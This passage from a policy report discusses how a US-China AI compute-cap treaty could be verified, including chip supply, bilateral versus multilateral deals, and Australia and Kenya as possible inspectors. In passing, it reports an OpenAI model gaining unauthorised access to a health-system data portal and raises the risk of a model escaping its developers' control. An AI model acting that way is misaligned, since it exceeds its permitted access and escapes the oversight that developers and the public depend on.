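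Obtaining the chips might be harder than paying for them, because they would come mainly from American or Chinese suppliers and governments can withhold export licences. AsiaOne reports that in November the United States took steps to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. A rule like that could affect a secretariat in Vienna that let Chinese engineers use its American chips. The treaty should therefore guarantee the supply in advance, and the secretariat should keep machines from both countries so that it can compare their results.

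Even a well-funded secretariat would depend on members for tips, since it would have no spies. It could at least refuse to repeat accusations it had not checked, and keep a confidential record of which government supplied each tip, which representatives of several states could inspect. To protect its findings from pressure, it could have two teams from differently aligned countries analyse the same records separately and publish any disagreement. These measures would not remove the vetoes held by the United States and China, which the parties would have to negotiate away.

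### Should the two powers go first?

Speed is a serious argument for an agreement between the United States and China alone. According to the Epoch AI figures, about 82% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the two countries, so they could restrict most of the world's large training runs without other countries' agreement. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that efforts to keep AI under control lack time more than money or chips, and that the two governments could create more time. A worldwide treaty might take far too long. Negotiators started work on the nuclear test ban in 1994, and it has still not entered into force.

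Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government in July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodo argues that such tools would let the United States and China slow down without trusting each other naively.

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, but the talks have so far produced only a dialogue, an undefined warning channel and a promise about military decisions. An agreement between two governments is simpler to negotiate, but both still have to want one. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026) recommends a more modest approach called "AI safety in parallel".

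Supporters also argue that inspection between two countries exposes fewer secrets. Fewer people would see them, but an American company has more to fear from a Chinese inspector than from a Kenyan one, because China has the engineers and chips to use what the inspector learns. The Asia Society likewise warns that concerns about access and relative advantage could undermine talks between the United States and China. Engineers from countries without frontier labs might sometimes be more acceptable inspectors, provided they could keep what they saw from both rivals.

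The main objection is that other countries would bear the risks of cheating without seeing the evidence. If a dangerous model escaped its developers' control or helped someone attack computer networks, the damage would spread beyond the United States and China. The two powers might also keep quiet about a breach because disclosing it would be awkward, or raise the cap for themselves while holding everyone else to the old one.

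Defenders can reply that the rivals have strong reasons to expose each other. This gives a third state some protection against a secret American or Chinese training run when one rival gains from embarrassing the other, but much less when both gain from silence. A joint accusation against a smaller country would be a particularly difficult case. Agreement between Washington and Beijing would usually be good evidence, but both might also want to keep out a new competitor, and the accused would have no neutral body to appeal to.

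This choice need not be permanent. Scher and colleagues propose building up to their treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. The United States and China could start alone and tell other governments which claims they had checked, how, and with what result, without handing over companies' records. They could also let outside engineers examine the meters before installation. Another state still could not confirm for itself that the cap was holding, but it could notice if a site dropped off the list or if the two governments stopped reporting on a method that had worked the month before.

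## Australia: a state without frontier labs as a possible verifier

Other countries would trust American and Chinese power meters more if engineers from a third country had examined them, but those engineers would need somewhere to train. *AI needs trust*, published by the Australian think tank the Lowy Institute in its magazine *The Interpreter* on 28 September 2026, proposes that Australia develop this expertise. It calls for a government-funded research programme, planned jointly by the country's nuclear safeguards office and its AI Safety Institute, and open to universities, start-ups and data-centre operators. Operators could also volunteer to install measuring equipment and let researchers study the readings.

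The paper argues that Australia's lack of frontier labs is an advantage. A verifier with its own labs might inspect them leniently, or use inspections to learn competitors' methods. Australia has no frontier lab to protect and no frontier programme that could use stolen secrets. The paper acknowledges that China and the United States are unlikely to trust an American ally equally, so it recommends that Australia contribute to a multilateral body rather than act as a neutral referee.

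The article's precedent is the nuclear test ban. The negotiators worked by consensus, so India was able to block the text alone. In 1996 Australia took the draft to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. This shows that a state without nuclear weapons can rescue a treaty through diplomacy. But India has never signed the treaty, which is still not in force. The same manoeuvre would achieve less for AI, because a treaty that the United States refused to join would leave out most of the world's AI compute.

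### Ability and acceptance

A smaller state that wants to check other countries needs both the technical ability and the parties' acceptance of it as an inspector, and it can easily have only one of these. Britain accepted Norwegian inspectors in 2010, but they knew too little about weapons sites to ask the right questions. The American technicians who worked for UNSCOM in Iraq had the ability, but their hidden antennas gave Iraq a good argument for keeping inspectors out.

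How much a state needs other parties' acceptance depends on the verification task. Australia can test power meters at home, or judge an ally's accusation for its own purposes, without asking anyone else. It can re-analyse another country's power readings only if someone shares them. It needs China's consent to send an engineer into a Chinese data centre, and its alliance with the United States matters most for that task.

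### What Australia already has

The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO) is part of the foreign ministry. Its *Annual Report 2024-25* marks the office's 50th anniversary and covers its work on nuclear safeguards, chemical weapons and the test ban. ASNO also runs Verify, a programme that develops new safeguards methods. The May 2026 budget gives the office A$35.3 million over two years, according to the consultancy GRACosway (2026). ASNO's staff know how to work with an international inspectorate. Australia also gives the IAEA technical help, as Goodall (2026) told the agency's board in *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025*.

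Australia hosts 21 facilities of the nuclear test-ban monitoring network, the third most of any country and about 6% of the planned total. They cover oceans and Antarctic territory where few other countries could host a station. Their staff know how to maintain equipment that other governments rely on, but seismologists would still have to learn to interpret power readings from AI chips.

The AI Safety Institute is newer and smaller. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of briefings for ministers, puts the institute's funding at A$29.8 million over four years, with A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. The Lowy article puts the four-year total at A$29.9 million. Of the four planned teams, one tests advanced AI systems, and the others track risks, advise agencies and deal with regulators.

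That is about A$7.5 million a year on average, though Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget* reports only A$3.5 million for the first year. The British institute receives A$120 million a year, 16 times the Australian average. Funding may also affect access. *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an opinion article in Pearls and Irritations, credits Britain's funding for its early access to new models, including Anthropic's Mythos, which Australia had no chance to test.

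Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for technology, reported in the speech *AI Safety Forum* that Australia's AI Safety Institute began testing frontier models in its first month, and that agreements with Britain and Canada give it access to their testing methods. Anthropic has also agreed to joint safety evaluations. The institute names the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency, as a technical partner. That partnership would help Australia investigate an undeclared data centre, but it would worry a Chinese company if an Australian wanted to inspect its site.

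Australian researchers have contributed to international tests of AI models, and ASNO already works with universities on verification techniques. CSIRO, the national science agency, leads a project on how people can oversee and verify capable AI systems, where verification means checking that a system does what people intend. A treaty inspector would also want to know how much computation went into training a system, which is a separate research problem.

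The Lowy article also counts 160 data centres in Australia and 90 more in development. The count overstates what researchers could test there, because data centres are used for many kinds of computing, and the Carnegie Endowment knew of no major concentration of AI chips operating in the country. The power-monitoring experiments have so far used one chip and simulations, so a site with a few hundred AI chips would still be a useful next step.

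### The missing mandate

No Australian body has the job of checking an AI agreement. ASNO's *Statement of Intent* (2026) ties the office's regulatory work to non-proliferation treaties. The AI Safety Institute's three goals are to test AI, support regulators and shape AI governance. The department's briefings state that the institute has no statutory powers and is not a compliance body. The Lowy paper identifies the gap between these two institutions as the place for AI verification.

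A third institution may soon join them. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that on 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a regulator for frontier AI companies operating in Australia, after an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to the public health system. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and report incidents quickly. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* also lists risk assessments and regular safety disclosures among the requirements.

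None of these duties involves counting chips or measuring training runs. But the government plans to legislate in 2027, and it could add a requirement to declare large clusters and their uses. Australian officials would then have declarations to check before any treaty existed. A regulator that can impose penalties would be better placed to demand these declarations than an advisory institute.

The Australian government has shown interest in the broader goal. Xinhua's *AI transforming foundations of global power* (2026) quotes Foreign Minister Penny Wong as saying that the race to develop frontier AI should not reward "speed over prudence", and that this means building trust between countries.

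Australia has also shown that it can set up a specialised regulator quickly. The *2026-27 Budget Staffing Table* (2026), compiled by the public-sector union CPSU, shows the new regulator for naval nuclear safety growing from 77 staff to 92. The Department of Defence's *Portfolio Additional Estimates Statements 2025-26* (2026) puts the regulator's budget at A$50 million for 2026–27, rising to A$77 million two years later. The 2026–27 budget is roughly A$550,000 per employee, including equipment and other costs. At that rate, the AI Safety Institute's average budget would pay for about 14 people, and the institute already has other work to do.

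### How impartial would Australia be?

Having no frontier labs gives Australia less to protect and less use for rivals' secrets, but both advantages could weaken. In a speech at the University of Sydney, Albanese said the government was serious about attracting frontier AI investment, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. If an American company trained its models in Australia, the government would have jobs and tax revenue to protect, even though the lab was foreign. Hendry (2026) reports in *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra* that local companies and experts told a Senate committee that Australia should build its own AI from the ground up. If it succeeded, rivals' secrets would become more useful to it.

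The United States can also put pressure on Australia. The Lowy Institute's *Australia wants to regulate AI the way it tamed social media* reports that President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad. An Australian government that wants those data centres might hesitate to accuse an American lab of breaking a cap.

China would probably worry more about Australia passing Chinese companies' secrets to the United States than about Australia using them itself. Australia and the United States are allies that share intelligence, and in October they agreed with India and Japan to fund AI projects in the Indo-Pacific that some observers saw as a defence against Chinese AI. Even ASNO's record might not reassure China, because ASNO supports the nuclear propulsion agreement under AUKUS. China has objected to AUKUS, the pact through which the United States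 and Britain are helping Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines.

The modest claim holds despite these objections. Australia could publish methods that anyone can test, and its engineers could serve in mixed teams with colleagues from states closer to China. Australia would be a poor choice to inspect a Chinese data centre by itself.

### Kenya: the same lack of labs with fewer specialists

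The Lowy argument about impartiality also applies to Kenya and most other countries, since they have no frontier labs either. Australia stands out mainly for its ability to verify. Kenya may even be easier for both China and the United States to accept. Chinese state loans paid for most of its new railway from Mombasa to Nairobi, and the United States named it a major non-NATO ally in 2024. Those ties expose Kenya to pressure from both sides, but neither could easily call it the other's agent.

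Kenya has less to build on than Australia. The test-ban treaty assigns it two monitoring stations, compared with Australia's 21, and its government chemists scored on three of seven chemicals in the latest OPCW test. But Kenya is linked to other countries' AI testers through the international network of AI safety institutes, which it and Australia helped found.

The table gives rough estimates of what each country would need, assuming that re-analysing evidence takes the same five specialisms as the regional team described earlier. Australia would have three or four people in each specialism, and Kenya one or two. The Australian costs use the naval regulator's figure of A$550,000 per employee.

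| Level of capacity | Australia (estimate) | Kenya (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Read a report critically | 3–5 people, mostly from the AI Safety Institute | 2–3 people from a university, the electricity grid and the foreign ministry |
| Re-analyse shared data | 15–20 people, A$8–11 million a year | 5–8 people using a secretariat's software, or 2–3 in a regional team |
| Collect evidence | 60–90 people, A$33–50 million a year, plus the intelligence services | 2–3 analysts with purchased images, and 1–2 inspectors lent to an international team |

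Australia could reach the first level almost at once by giving the task to a few existing staff. The second level would cost more than the AI Safety Institute's average budget, though much less than the naval regulator's. Even at the third level, Australia would depend on other countries to let its inspectors in.

For Kenya, the first level is realistic and probably the best value. Three people could question the assumptions behind an ally's estimate. A national team of five would be fragile, because Kenya would lose its hardware-security expertise if the team's only specialist took a job abroad. Joining a regional team would reduce this risk. Kenya could also lend an international team an inspector, who would return with experience that Kenya could not buy.

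### Can people who have never trained a frontier model recognise one being trained?

After Wong's speech, Prins Ralston, the head of the Australian Computer Society, criticised Australia's habit of sending technology work offshore, saying "you can't shape a technology you can't operate" (Information Age, *AI making foreign interference 'faster, cheaper', Wong warns*, 2026). A similar objection applies to verification, since an inspector who has never trained a frontier model may not recognise forbidden training. Cohen and Levinthal's research and the inspectors' experience with Iraq's magnets at Tarmiya both support this objection.

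A state can carry out some checks without experience training frontier models. Inspectors can count chips and install power meters without ever having trained a model. Kimpson's monitor, trained only on examples of permitted work, flagged hidden training on a small model. Similarly, Sweden became expert at detecting nuclear tests without ever building a bomb.

The objection is much stronger when inspectors have to estimate the size of a run. In the opening example, whether the run on 20,000 chips broke the cap depended on the share of peak performance the chips achieved. An engineer who has managed a run on that scale knows how often chips fail, how long restarts take and what share of the peak is plausible. Someone who has only trained small models might accept an operator's false explanation for a low share.

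Australia can hire some of this experience. Charlton said the AI Safety Institute's team includes people who have worked at Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, but did not say whether any of them had trained a frontier model. A few recruits would still need colleagues who could understand their work, and some might hope to return to a company they were inspecting.

The rest of the team needs practice. Australia can't record a training run in Texas without the operator's help, whereas Sweden could record Soviet nuclear tests from its own soil. But Australia could buy 64 H100s for about US$2 million, at the price used earlier. At 40% of peak, they would perform about 6.6 × 10^22 operations in 30 days, a fifteenth of the lowest proposed cap. Engineers could use these chips to rehearse declarations, re-runs and disguised training, but wouldn't see the failures and delays that occur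 with 20,000 chips. Under the Scher draft, an American and a Chinese inspector would have to approve even this practice run.

To learn about larger runs, Australian engineers would have to observe a company's work. An American lab that trained models in Australia could offer that experience, but Australia would then have more reason to stay on good terms with the lab. Australia could limit this problem by inviting engineers from Kenya, and from countries closer to China, to observe the same runs and keep their own copies of the power readings. Those engineers could check Australia's conclusions, and Kenya would gain the experience without buying the chips.
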